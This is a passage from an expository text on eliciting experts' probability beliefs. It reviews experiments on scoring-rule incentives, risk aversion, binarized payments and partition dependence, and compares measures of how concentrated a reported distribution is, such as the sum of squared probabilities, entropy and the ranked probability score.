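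The problem is worse if she can also bet on the outcome. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, analysed an expert who can place a bet that wins her k dollars for every dollar staked if the event happens. They found that, over a range of beliefs, she always reports the probability 1/(1 + k), because she uses the report to balance her income between the outcomes and adjusts her bet to reflect her beliefs. At even odds, k is 1 and she reports one half throughout this range, so the analyst would learn more from the size of her bet.

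Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 people, mostly university students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each participant considered 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they picked one of 149 pairs of payments generated by the quadratic rule, with one payment if the event happened and the other if it did not. Each pair corresponded to a reported probability.

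The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. The other six groups faced the following changes:

- One group could earn ten times as much, and the maximum slightly exceeded a graduate's average monthly starting salary.
- Another saw the same large payments but knew that they were hypothetical, and received a fixed 3,000 francs.
- Two groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.
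- Two groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event and get back two or four times their stake if it happened.

The control group overstated small probabilities, understated large ones, and reported honestly at around one half. Participants who could earn ten times as much distorted their reports significantly more, so raising b would have increased their distortion. Those with hypothetical payments were less biased, but their answers were noisier. The bonuses significantly lowered the reported probabilities, as the theory predicted, and participants who bet more on an event also misreported its probability more.

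The sizes of these effects did not always match the predictions. Participants also distorted their reports more when the probabilities were hard to calculate or involved an extra coin toss, which expected utility cannot explain because the probabilities were the same. Risk aversion predicts the direction of the errors well, but an analyst could not rely on it alone to correct them.

### Correcting reports afterwards

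One remedy is to let each expert distort her reports and have the analyst correct them afterward. The analyst first offers her the same payments for events with known probabilities. If she chooses the payments for a report of 0.70 when the known probability is 0.80, he reads her later reports of 0.70 as beliefs of 0.80. He doesn't need to know whether she shaded her reports because she is risk averse or because she distorts the weights she gives to probabilities.

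Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, tried this with 21 students. The students watched sequences of 20 coin tosses and reported the probability that each sequence came from a false coin, which repeated its previous result 70% of the time. They then made nine choices, each among 21 gambles with known probabilities and with payments taken from the quadratic rule. Sonnemans and Offerman drew a line through each student's choices to convert reports into beliefs, and excluded three students whose lines went down as well as up.

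The correction changed very little. In 79% of cases, the corrected belief was within five percentage points of the report, and the average moved only from 60.8% to 60.3%. The sample was small and the stakes were low, since a student could earn at most about 56 US cents from one report. The result is therefore compatible with the large distortions in Burkina Faso, where payments were much higher.

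Offerman and colleagues developed the method further in 2009, measuring each person's reports for events with known probabilities and using them to correct that person's reports about uncertain events. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) praises the method's simplicity but notes that the same person has to do both tasks with the same incentives. The method also assumes that each person distorts vague probabilities in the same way as known ones. The extra coin toss in Burkina Faso gives some reason to doubt this assumption. No correction can separate beliefs that all lead to the same report of one half.

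Andersen and colleagues instead estimate risk attitudes and beliefs together. They gave 140 participants choices between lotteries with known chances and prizes from $0 to $100, and a scoring task with payments in the same range. They then used a statistical model to find the risk attitudes and beliefs that best explained both sets of choices. For example, if a participant reports 0.67 and her utility is the square root of her payment, her belief must be about 0.72.

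This method carries the uncertainty about risk attitudes through to the estimated beliefs. It can also use lottery choices from other people in the same population, so the expert need not make lottery choices as well as report beliefs. In the experiment, the corrected beliefs differed significantly from the raw reports, but the corrections depend on whether the analyst assumes expected utility or the rank-dependent model.

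### Paying with a chance of a prize

The analyst can also remove the reason for the distortion by paying the expert with a chance of winning a fixed prize. He converts her score into a probability of (S + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and holds a draw. With a $50 prize, she receives either $50 or nothing, so a flatter report cannot give her a safer amount in between. If her overall chance of winning is P, her expected utility is

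P × u(50) + (1 − P) × u(0).

Her expected utility increases with P whatever her utility function, as long as she prefers $50 to nothing. Her average score and P are both highest when she reports honestly. In the two-firm example, an honest report gives her a 96% chance of the prize if A wins and a 36% chance if B wins, which is 84% overall. Reporting 0.737 lowers the overall chance to 83.6%. For any honest report, the overall chance equals (1 + C)/2.

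Hossain and Okui (2010), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, named the method and gave a general proof. In their version, the expert wins the prize if her squared error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. The rule also works for many people who do not follow expected utility. Someone who distorts probabilities should still report honestly if she prefers a larger chance of the prize and first combines the chances under A and B into one overall chance.

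The rule does not correct for outside stakes. An expert who will gain $1,000 if A wins values the $50 prize more if A loses, so she still has a reason to understate A's probability. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can overcome this unless the analyst knows the expert's utility function completely. The analyst's best protection is to ask about such interests beforehand and choose experts who have none.

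Hossain and Okui tested the rule on 153 students in Japan. They told each student how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and asked for the probability of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each student made one report rewarded with a quadratic cash payment and one rewarded with a chance of a prize. The reports were closer to the true probability when the reward was a chance of a prize. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result when each participant was offered only one of the two rewards.

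### What happens when people see the payoffs

*Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014) compared the two ways of paying people to report a whole distribution. The researchers showed 126 students at Georgia State University a spinning bingo cage that held 100 red and white balls, then covered it. The students reported their beliefs about the percentage of red balls by spreading 100 tokens over ten intervals. One group of 65 received 25 + 25S dollars, and the other 61 received a chance of winning a prize, with the chance based on the same score.

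The average reported percentage was 2.07 points higher with chance payments, a difference that could easily have arisen by luck (p = 0.23). Both groups' averages were close to the true percentage in most sessions. The main exception was a session with 11 red balls, where the cash group's average was 25%. Harrison and colleagues attributed this to three students who seemed to have misunderstood the task. Without them, the average was 16%.

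Theory predicts this result, since risk aversion should have little effect when beliefs are spread over ten intervals. But the students would have produced the same result if they had ignored how they were paid. A related experiment on a yes-or-no event, where risk aversion should matter more, provides more convincing evidence. Harrison and colleagues report that the chance payments did change the answers in that experiment.

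The comparison of averages is also weak evidence about C, because an expert can flatten a symmetrical distribution, which lowers C, without moving its average, as in the ten-interval price example. The bingo-cage experiment therefore supports using either payment to estimate an average, but it does not show that both produce equally concentrated reports.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested directly for flattening. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. Every student was paid with a chance of winning $8 and was told that an accurate report would maximize that chance. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the payment.

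| What students learned | Wrong reports when the chance was 50% | Wrong reports when it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% | Reports that moved towards 50% in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description in words of how the draw worked | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
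| Nothing more | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who saw the full payoffs were more than twice as likely to misreport an uneven chance as those who saw none. Another group learned the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round, and their share of wrong reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

The payoffs make reports closer to 50% tempting. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The gain is larger than the loss, but blue is less likely, so her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. A student who doesn't weight the two changes by the probability of each urn may see only a loss of 5 points and a gain of 15. Others may want a reasonable chance of winning whichever urn it is, and some students said they reported 50% because it guaranteed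 a 75% chance. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

The same pattern appeared when students had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which is harder than repeating a known probability and closer to what an expert does. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, students who saw the payoffs reported exactly one half in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who did not.

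Danz and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to finish first, second, third or fourth in a group of four on an arithmetic task. Without the payoff figures, men were more confident than women. With the figures, the reports were flatter and the difference disappeared. An analyst comparing C between men and women could therefore have found a difference or none, depending on whether the instructions included the payoff figures.

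Harrison and colleagues varied the form of payment, while Danz and colleagues paid everyone in chances and varied the explanation. The flattened reports under chance payments show that removing the effect of risk aversion in theory is not enough to make people report honestly. They do not show that cash would have been better, and in Hossain and Okui's direct comparison it was worse.

An expert still needs to know, before she answers, that her payment depends on her accuracy. The results from the verbal description suggest that the analyst can tell her this without showing her a table of payoffs. He can explain how the draw works, say that an honest report gives her the best chance of the prize, and offer to show her the figures. Only one of the 60 students who received no figures asked to see them.

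## Choosing the categories and collecting the reports

An expert who wants to report honestly still needs a question with only one right answer. "Who will win the contract?" is ambiguous because the client might split the work between two firms, or announce a winner and then withdraw the award after a complaint. The expert and the analyst could then disagree about which category occurred, and therefore about how much the analyst owes her.

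### Writing a question that can be settled

A better version gives a source and a date: "Which firm will the client name as the winner in the first award notice on its website, on or before 30 June?" The notice settles the question even if a court later overturns the award. The analyst also has to allow for none of the three firms winning. He can add a fourth category for every other result, including no notice by 30 June, or he can cancel the question in those cases and pay the expert a fixed sum. If he chooses to cancel, her report gives her probabilities conditional on one of the three winning, and she still does best by reporting honestly because her report doesn't affect the fixed sum.

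Quantities also need precise definitions. Statistical offices often revise their first estimate of inflation, so the analyst has to specify which release counts. Intervals labelled "2% to 3%" and "3% to 4%" both include exactly 3%, a problem that the wording "at least 2% but less than 3%" avoids. The analyst can also name a referee in advance, with no stake in the outcome, to settle disputes that nobody foresaw. Decision analysts check a question with a thought experiment called the clarity test, which it passes if someone who knew the whole future could pick the right category without asking what the words mean.

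The analyst must then decide where the intervals begin and end. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, discuss a question about the change in a person's earnings over a year, with boundaries at −12%, −6%, 0%, 6% and 12%. Someone who is sure of a rise above 12% would put all her probability in the top interval, even if she had no idea whether the rise would be 15% or 40%. Her C would be 1, as if she were certain of the exact figure. Asking a few people in a pilot for the lowest and highest values they consider plausible can reveal this problem. Narrower intervals capture more detail, but de Haan proved that they also weaken the penalty for misreporting.

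### How the layout changes the answer

Even well-written categories influence the answer. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over whatever categories they see, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the effect appeared with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

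Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Participants in one experiment estimated their chance of ranking first in a randomly formed group of four. Some divided their probability between ranking first and not ranking first, and gave themselves a 38% chance on average. Others, with the same incentives to be accurate, divided it among all four ranks and gave themselves only 22%. Since exactly one person in four can rank first, the average should be 25%. People therefore look overconfident with the first layout but not with the second.

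The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. Depending on the categories, sports bettors gave a team an average chance of 38% or 46%, and members of a household panel run by the German central bank put the chance of inflation between −2% and 2% at 6% or 9%.

Zihlmann describes such answers as a mixture of the person's belief and an equal split:

ri = (1 − α)qi + α/n,

where α is the weight on the equal split and n is the number of categories. To estimate α, he assigned people at random to different layouts. In a task with 104 participants, a computer secretly chose an urn and drew a ball from it, and the participants estimated the probability that it had chosen urn A. Splitting the other urn into two identical urns left the correct answer unchanged but lowered the average report from 50.0% to 45.6%. An equal split would give urn A one half in the first case and one third in the second.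 Comparing the change in the reports with the change in the equal split gives an α of about 0.26.

The formula also shows what the drift does to C. Every reported probability is closer to 1/n than the belief by a factor of 1 − α, so

C of the report − 1/n = (1 − α)² × (C of the belief − 1/n).

With α at 0.26, the reported C is only 55% as far above the minimum as the true C. The expert on the three bids would report her original belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as about (0.457, 0.309, 0.235), which lowers C from 0.38 to 0.36. After favourable news, her belief of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has a C of 0.66, but her report would have a C of 0.51. The analyst would therefore measure sharpening of 0.15 instead of the true 0.28.

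He could also accidentally change the ranking of the firms' reported chances. Suppose he splits the third firm's win into two categories, one with a local partner and one without, and she thinks both are equally likely. If α stays the same, her reported probabilities for the two add up to 0.28, up from 0.23 when the firm had a single category. With enough such splits, the third firm's total would exceed B's.

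Wording can have the same effect without any list of categories. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. In one of the original experiments, participants read part of a recommendation letter and then judged whether a job applicant would succeed. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it compared the applicant with the other candidates.

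Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans online and confirmed the effect in most of the scenarios, but not when people chose between bets instead of stating probabilities. Espinosa (2025) reviewed the replication in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* and counted seven estimates in the original direction but smaller, two indistinguishable from zero and only one that matched the original. The analyst should therefore expect some drift, but the early effects are a poor guide to its size.

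### Precautions against partition dependence

The simplest precaution is to show every expert the same categories in both rounds. This keeps the effect of changing the categories from being mistaken for a change in the experts' beliefs, though it does not remove the drift. The analyst should also avoid listing one firm's prospects in more detail than another's unless someone needs the detail. Choosing experts who know the subject well also helps, since Fox and Clemen found less drift among them.

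With a large enough group, the analyst can follow Zihlmann and assign experts to two layouts at random. He can then estimate α from the difference in the average reports and work backwards to the belief:

(ri − α/n) / (1 − α).

In the ranking experiment, the two averages imply an α of about 0.64, and the corrected average is about 17% with either layout. By this estimate, the participants were underconfident, although one of the layouts made them look overconfident. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) also models stated probabilities as a mixture of this kind to try to reduce the bias.

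The correction works better for averages than for individuals. It uses the same α for everyone, so it exaggerates the confidence of an expert who did not drift. In the urn experiment, the corrected figure was at least as close to the correct probability as the original report about 80% of the time, but its average error was not significantly smaller. The estimates of α, 0.26 and 0.64, differ too much for an analyst to use a value from another study, and three or four experts are too few to estimate α reliably.

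### Tokens, quantiles and point predictions

The usual interface gives the expert 100 tokens, each worth one percentage point, to spread over the categories. A bar above each category grows as she adds tokens, and the screen shows how much she would earn if that category occurred. Suppose the payment is 25 + 25S dollars and she has placed 50 tokens on firm A, 30 on firm B and 20 on the third firm. If she moves one token from B to A, her payment if A occurs rises by about 40 cents, while her payment falls by about 60 cents if B occurs and by about 10 cents if the third firm does.

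This display shows the trade-off, but the experiments by Danz and colleagues suggest that it can also tempt people to flatten their reports. The analyst can keep the tokens and hide the payments. Starting with all the tokens unplaced is also sensible, since an equal split on the opening screen would encourage the drift described above. The program should refuse a report that doesn't add up to 100.

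Another approach is to fix the probabilities and ask for the values. The analyst might ask for a price that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. That price is the 0.25 quantile of her distribution. Eyting and Schmidt avoid mentioning probabilities by asking for several point predictions with different penalties for guessing too low and too high.

Suppose each unit of underestimation costs the expert a, and each unit of overestimation costs her b. Raising her prediction slightly saves her a for each unit if the outcome is higher than the prediction, and costs her b for each unit if it is lower. If F is her probability that the outcome is lower, she does best where the two effects balance:

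a(1 − F) = bF, so F = a/(a + b).

When the loss from overestimating is three times the loss from underestimating, F is one quarter and her prediction is her 0.25 quantile. She predicts her median if the losses are equal, and her 0.75 quantile if the ratio is reversed.

Eyting and Schmidt compared this method with fixed intervals in an experiment with 282 people in Frankfurt. Participants predicted the sum of ten dice rolls, the number of dots on a screen, a random number, a ball drawn from an urn and a past temperature. They answered once before and once after receiving a weak or strong hint. One group stated the probability of each of four equal intervals, and the other made three point predictions. Both groups were paid with a chance of winning €10.

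The interval reports were too narrow in eight of the fifteen combinations of task and information, while the point predictions showed no such overconfidence in any. Participants also finished the point predictions faster, but their point predictions about the dots and the temperature were off-centre, while their interval reports were not. Eyting and Schmidt think the interval boundaries gave uninformed people a useful clue about the likely range. A strong hint removed the error for the temperature.

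These results favour point predictions when experts are well informed but hold very different views, because no single set of intervals will suit all of them. But point predictions have a serious drawback for measuring C. The three quartiles always divide an expert's distribution into four intervals with a probability of one quarter each, so the C of those four probabilities is 0.25 however confident she is. Her confidence shows only in how close together the quartiles are. To calculate C on fixed categories, the analyst has to fit a curve through the three points, and Eyting and Schmidt found that measures of spread depend heavily on the choice of curve. Their own finding of overconfidence partly depends on this choice too, although they used the best-fitting curve for each method.

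### Instructions and practice

Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, offer a useful model for explaining the payment. They told 379 participants in Jena, Germany, that their pay depended on how closely their estimates matched the outcome, and that truthful answers would maximize their expected earnings. Participants could ask for the formula after the experiment, but only two did. The researchers also told participants to give equal probabilities to intervals they thought equally likely, and to concentrate probability in one or two intervals only if they felt confident.

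An analyst who intends to measure C should be careful with the last piece of advice, because giving it means telling people directly how concentrated their answers should be. Eyting and Schmidt also caution against promising everyone that truthful answers pay best. That promise is safer when the reward is a chance of a prize than when it is cash.

Comprehension questions help to catch people who have not understood the task. Before bidding in an auction against a computer, Crosetto and colleagues' participants had to calculate the probability that the computer's bid would fall in each of five ranges. In most versions, the computer drew its bid at random from the numbers 1 to 100. About 72% of participants got the range from 1 to 10 right at the first attempt, but around 60% made a mistake on each of the other ranges. A common mistake was to give the range from 16 to 56 a probability of 40%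 instead of 41%. Participants could continue only when all their answers were correct.

Practice questions can then get people used to the interface. The most useful are those with known probabilities, such as the total of two dice, because the analyst can see how each person distorts her reports. He does not need to show the score after every round, and the experiments by Danz and colleagues are a reason to avoid doing so.

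### Peaks that should not be there

The participants in Jena passed their comprehension test, placed their bids, and then divided 100 percentage points among five equal intervals to show where they thought the computer's bid would fall. The correct answer was 20 points in each. Nearly 73% gave a different answer, and 54% gave a distribution with a peak inside the range. On average, the five intervals received 14, 23, 28, 21 and 14 points.

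The average report has a C of 0.214, only slightly above the minimum of 0.2. But averaging cancels out differences between people, so the average C of the individual reports must have been higher. More than a fifth of the participants were at least 30 percentage points away from the correct cumulative probability at one of the boundaries.

Risk aversion can't explain the peaks, because it flattens reports. At most 13 of the 379 answers fit the pattern expected if participants were using their reports to insure against losing the auction. Misunderstanding was not the main cause either. Among the 59 people who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, 57% reported an interior peak, compared with 54% of the others. Participants who reported a higher chance of high bids by the computer also tended to bid more, which suggests that at least some of them believed what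 they reported.

Partition dependence cannot produce such a peak, because the equal split was also the right answer. The two biases push C in opposite directions, and Zihlmann's correction would make the central peak worse by moving every probability further from 0.2. The peak is a concern mainly for ordered quantities such as prices, since a list of firms has no natural middle. An analyst can test for it by including a random draw among the practice questions. If an expert gives a peaked distribution for the draw, the analyst should be slower to treat a modest peak in her price forecast as a sign of knowledge.

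### Does building a distribution make people more cautious?

Having to consider every category might make an expert less sure of her best guess. Earlier research supported this idea, because ranges calculated from people's full distributions tend to be wider than the ranges they state directly. Hu and Simmons tested the idea in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, using a series of experiments in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences.

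Hu and Simmons mostly found the same difference in the ranges. In one experiment, participants predicted what percentage of the others would prefer pancakes to waffles. Those who directly stated a range they were 90% sure contained the answer gave one about 33 points wide, compared with about 41 points for the corresponding range calculated from full distributions. Football scores were an exception in one study, where the directly stated ranges were wider. They think this may be because the categories limited how far a distribution could extend.

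But building a distribution tended to raise people's stated confidence. In an experiment on basketball scores, people who only made a prediction thought they had a 57% chance of coming within a given distance of the right score. Those who also built a distribution put the chance at 62%. Only about a third of the predictions in each group were that close, so building a distribution made overconfident people slightly more overconfident. In another experiment, with 1,915 people, building a distribution did not lead them to state wider ranges afterwards.

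Hu and Simmons suggest that people reinforce their first guess as they assign probability to values near it. In most of the experiments, participants who placed more probability near their best guess were more confident. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who were confident from the start would also build narrower distributions.

When an analyst compares C before and after a briefing, some of the change may therefore come from the first report, which may itself have made the expert more confident. A second group of experts who build distributions twice without a briefing would show the size of this effect. The effect was usually largest for the first prediction, which is another reason to begin with practice questions.

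### Chief risk officers

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online. In *Subjective Beliefs and Statistical Forecasts of Financial Risks*, Harrison and Phillips (2014) instead studied the chief risk officers of major international corporations. The officers gave full probability distributions for several financial risks and had an incentive to answer carefully. Harrison and Phillips compared their answers with statistical forecasts extrapolated from past data and examined how far the officers agreed with one another.

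The officers' assessments of the risks differed from the statistical forecasts. Harrison and Phillips argue that a risk manager can learn from such differences, and from disagreement among the experts. For example, an officer may know about a market change that is not yet in the data. Point forecasts would have hidden part of the difference, because two forecasts can give the same most likely value for an asset but different probabilities of a crash.

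The layout of the categories can also make an officer's distribution differ from a statistical model's. When a category is added, people, including experts, shift their probabilities towards an equal split, which a model does not do. If an officer's distribution is flatter than the model's, she may be more uncertain about the outcome than the model's distribution implies, or she may only have adjusted too little from an equal split. Asking some officers the same question with different intervals would help to separate the two explanations.

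### Does payment improve the answers?

The research on layout helps explain why comparisons of paid and unpaid answers have had mixed results. Payment can make people more careful and more honest, but it does little to prevent mistakes they don't notice. Participants in Jena could earn up to €4 for an accurate distribution, and most still missed an answer they had effectively been given.

The quadratic payment is particularly weak against partition dependence. A drift of α towards the equal split costs the expert

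b × α² × (C of the belief − 1/n)

on average. With b at $25 and α at 0.26, that is 8 cents for a belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 55 cents for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Even an expert who knew about the drift would gain little by correcting it. Zihlmann concludes that incentives are necessary for truthful answers but not sufficient to reveal what people believe. An analyst with a limited budget may therefore gain more from testing a second layout than from doubling the payment.

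Payment can also interfere with the decision the analyst wants to study, because the expert expects to earn more when the outcome is easy to predict. Suppose she manages the first firm's bid and must choose between a low price, with a 90% chance of winning, and a higher price, with a 50% chance. For a yes-or-no question about whether the firm will win, C is 0.82 with the low price and 0.50 with the higher one. If b is $25, the low price therefore raises her expected payment for the forecast by $8, regardless of which price is better for the firm.

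The sum is trivial for a large contract but not for a laboratory game in which a participant might earn $10. If the analyst pays her for either the decision or the forecast, chosen at random, the temptation is smaller but remains, because she may still be paid for the forecast. He can avoid the problem by recording her decision before telling her that he will pay her to forecast its result.

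## Calculating informativeness from a reported distribution

Once the expert has reported her probabilities, the analyst squares each one and adds up the squares:

C = Σpi² = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

Squaring gives large probabilities extra weight. Firm A has half the probability but contributes about two thirds of the total. A category with zero probability adds nothing, and the order of the categories makes no difference.

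### Three ways to read the number

Suppose the analyst labels five balls A, three B and two with the name of the third firm. He draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The chance of drawing A twice is 0.25, B twice 0.09, and the third firm twice 0.04. C is therefore the chance that two independent draws from the expert's distribution agree, here 38%.

C is also the quadratic score that an honest expert expects. The shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − C, measures her uncertainty. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) defines uncertainty more generally as the average improvement a person could make by knowing the outcome before acting. With a payment of 25 + 25S dollars, the expert expects $34.50, while someone who knew the winner would earn $50. The difference of $15.50 is 25 × (1 − C).

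The third reading is probably the easiest to explain to a client. If n outcomes are equally likely, C is 1/n, so 1/C is n. For an uneven distribution, 1/C is an effective number of outcomes. The expert's is 1/0.38 = 2.63, so she is slightly less uncertain than someone who thinks all three firms are equally likely. For the distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the effective number is 1.52. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, and a party with two seats hardly adds to the total.

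C also limits the probability of the favourite, which must lie between C and the square root of C. A client who knows only that C is 0.38 can work out that the expert gives her favourite a 38% to 62% chance.

### Questions with different numbers of categories

The lowest possible C is 0.5 with two categories, 0.33 with three and 0.1 with ten. To compare such questions, the analyst can rescale C so that an equal split always gives 0 and certainty always gives 1:

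(C − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

For the expert's report, the rescaled figure is (0.38 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.07. The numerator is the squared distance between her report and an equal split, and the denominator is the largest value that squared distance can take.

Rescaling can change the ranking of two reports. A report of (0.8, 0.2) on two firms has a C of 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 for a report of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on three. After rescaling, the first falls to 0.36 and the second to 0.49, because giving one firm a probability of 0.8 departs further from an equal split when there are three firms.

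But the rescaled figure depends on how many categories the analyst lists. If he adds a fourth firm and the expert gives it zero probability, C stays at 0.38 but the rescaled figure rises from 0.07 to 0.17. An analyst could make every expert look better informed by adding categories that no one considers possible, so rescaling is useful only when every category is a serious possibility.

### The same sum under other names

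Researchers in several fields have arrived at the sum of squared shares independently.

| Name | Formula | Typical use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of diversity | 1 − Σpi² | Variety within a population | Corrado Gini, 1912 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | Σpi² | Market shares of firms | Albert Hirschman, 1945 (as a square root); Orris Herfindahl, 1950 |
| Simpson's index | Σpi² | Shares of species in a habitat | Edward Simpson, 1949 |
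| Informational energy | Σpi² | Probability distributions in general | Octav Onicescu, 1966 |

The Gini index in this table is a different measure from the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from percentages, so market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 3,800 instead of 0.38. Their thresholds are no use for forecasts. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18 on our scale, but with three categories even an equal split has a C of 0.33.

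Researchers who study survey forecasts have made little use of the sum. Krüger and Pavlova (2023), in *Quantifying subjective uncertainty in survey expectations*, describe 1 − C as much less widely used than Shannon entropy and mention one study that applied it to aggregated answers from tendency surveys.

### Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy is −Σpi ln pi, and higher values mean more uncertainty. With two categories, it always ranks distributions in the same order as C. With more than two, the rankings can differ:

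| Report | C | Entropy | More concentrated according to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.94 | C |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Entropy |

Entropy is closely related to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome. For the even pair, one question is always enough. For the other report, it is best to ask about the favourite first and then go through the remaining outcomes, which takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 questions on average. Compared with C, entropy therefore rewards an expert more for ruling outcomes out and less for having a clear favourite.

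Which ranking is more useful depends on the decision. A supplier who can prepare for only one firm's design would rather have a 70% favourite, while one who must keep a team ready for every firm that might win would rather have two outcomes ruled out. An analyst who pays by the quadratic score has a further reason to use C, because it is the score his experts expect to receive.

Entropy also needs rescaling when the number of categories, n, varies, and the usual method is to divide it by its maximum, ln n. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) uses a normalized entropy for the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which has around 60 respondents per round. The forecasters spread their probability over nearly six intervals on average, and their mean normalized entropy is about 0.5.

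### Categories that have an order

C treats categories as interchangeable labels, which suits a list of firms but ignores how far apart prices are. Suppose the range from €0 to €50 is divided into five equal intervals. One expert splits her probability evenly between the second and third intervals, and another splits hers evenly between the lowest and the highest. Both distributions have a C of 0.5, although the first expert expects a price between €10 and €30 and the second expects either a crash or a boom.

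The variance would separate them, as would the expected ranked probability score that Krüger and Pavlova propose. To calculate the latter, the analyst adds up the probabilities from the lowest interval upwards, so that Pk is the total for the first k intervals, and then takes

ΣPk(1 − Pk).

This is the score an honest expert expects under the ranked probability score, a strictly proper rule for ordered categories in which lower scores are better. The table compares the measures, with standard deviations calculated by assigning all of each interval's probability to its midpoint.

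| Report on five price intervals | C | Entropy | Standard deviation | Expected ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | €5.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.52 | 0.94 | €7.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 in every interval | 0.20 | 1.61 | €14.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | €20.00 | 1.00 |

The two measures that use the order of the intervals give a higher uncertainty for the split between the extremes than for an equal split over all five intervals. Krüger and Pavlova prove that their measure always reaches its maximum at the split between the extremes. This is reasonable if the client will lose more money the further the price is from his plan. It describes the expert's knowledge less well, since she has ruled out three of the five intervals, perhaps because the price depends on a single court ruling.

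Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, explains how these measures are related. Each measure except Shannon entropy is half the average distance between two values drawn independently from the expert's distribution, for some definition of distance. The variance uses the squared difference, and the expected ranked probability score uses how many categories apart the draws are. Half of 1 − C uses a distance of 1 when the draws fall in different categories and 0 when they fall in the same one.

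The variance uses the most information about the categories, but the analyst often has to assume some of it. In the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumers, the lowest interval for inflation covers everything below −12% and the highest covers everything above 12%. Krüger and Pavlova found that nearly 39% of answers about inflation over the next year put some probability in at least one of these intervals. The analyst has to choose where they end, and the largest standard deviations are much larger with limits of ±38% than with limits of ±16%.

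Fitting a curve to the answers can also make the results sensitive to small changes in those answers. The standard method fits a triangle if the respondent uses one or two intervals and a more flexible curve if she uses three or more. Krüger and Pavlova took 15,961 answers that used two neighbouring intervals and moved one percentage point of probability into the next interval. When the point moved to the right, the rank correlation between the old and new standard deviations was only 0.38. Their measure rose by 0.0099 for every respondent, so the ranking stayed the same. C is also stable in this test, because moving one point into an empty interval lowers it by less than 0.02.

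For a question about an ordered quantity, the analyst can therefore report the expected ranked probability score alongside C. Both are simple sums of the reported probabilities. Together they show whether an expert has narrowed the range or only chosen between distant possibilities.

### Merging and splitting categories

If the analyst merges categories i and j, C rises by

(pi + pj)² − pi² − pj² = 2pipj.

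Suppose he replaces B and the third firm with a single category, "not A". C rises by 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, from 0.38 to 0.50, although the expert knows no more than before. Rescaling does not solve the problem, because the merged report is an even split between two categories and the rescaled figure falls from 0.07 to 0. Competition lawyers use the formula for the rise in C, twice the product of the two shares, to calculate how much a merger raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

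The effect is larger for prices, where every interval has a neighbour with a similar probability. In the earlier ten-interval example of risk aversion, the expert gave the lower five intervals probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, and the upper five the same probabilities in reverse order. Her C was 0.136. If the analyst merges neighbouring intervals in pairs, her report becomes (0.07, 0.25, 0.36, 0.25, 0.07) and C nearly doubles to 0.264. The rescaled figure also doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08.

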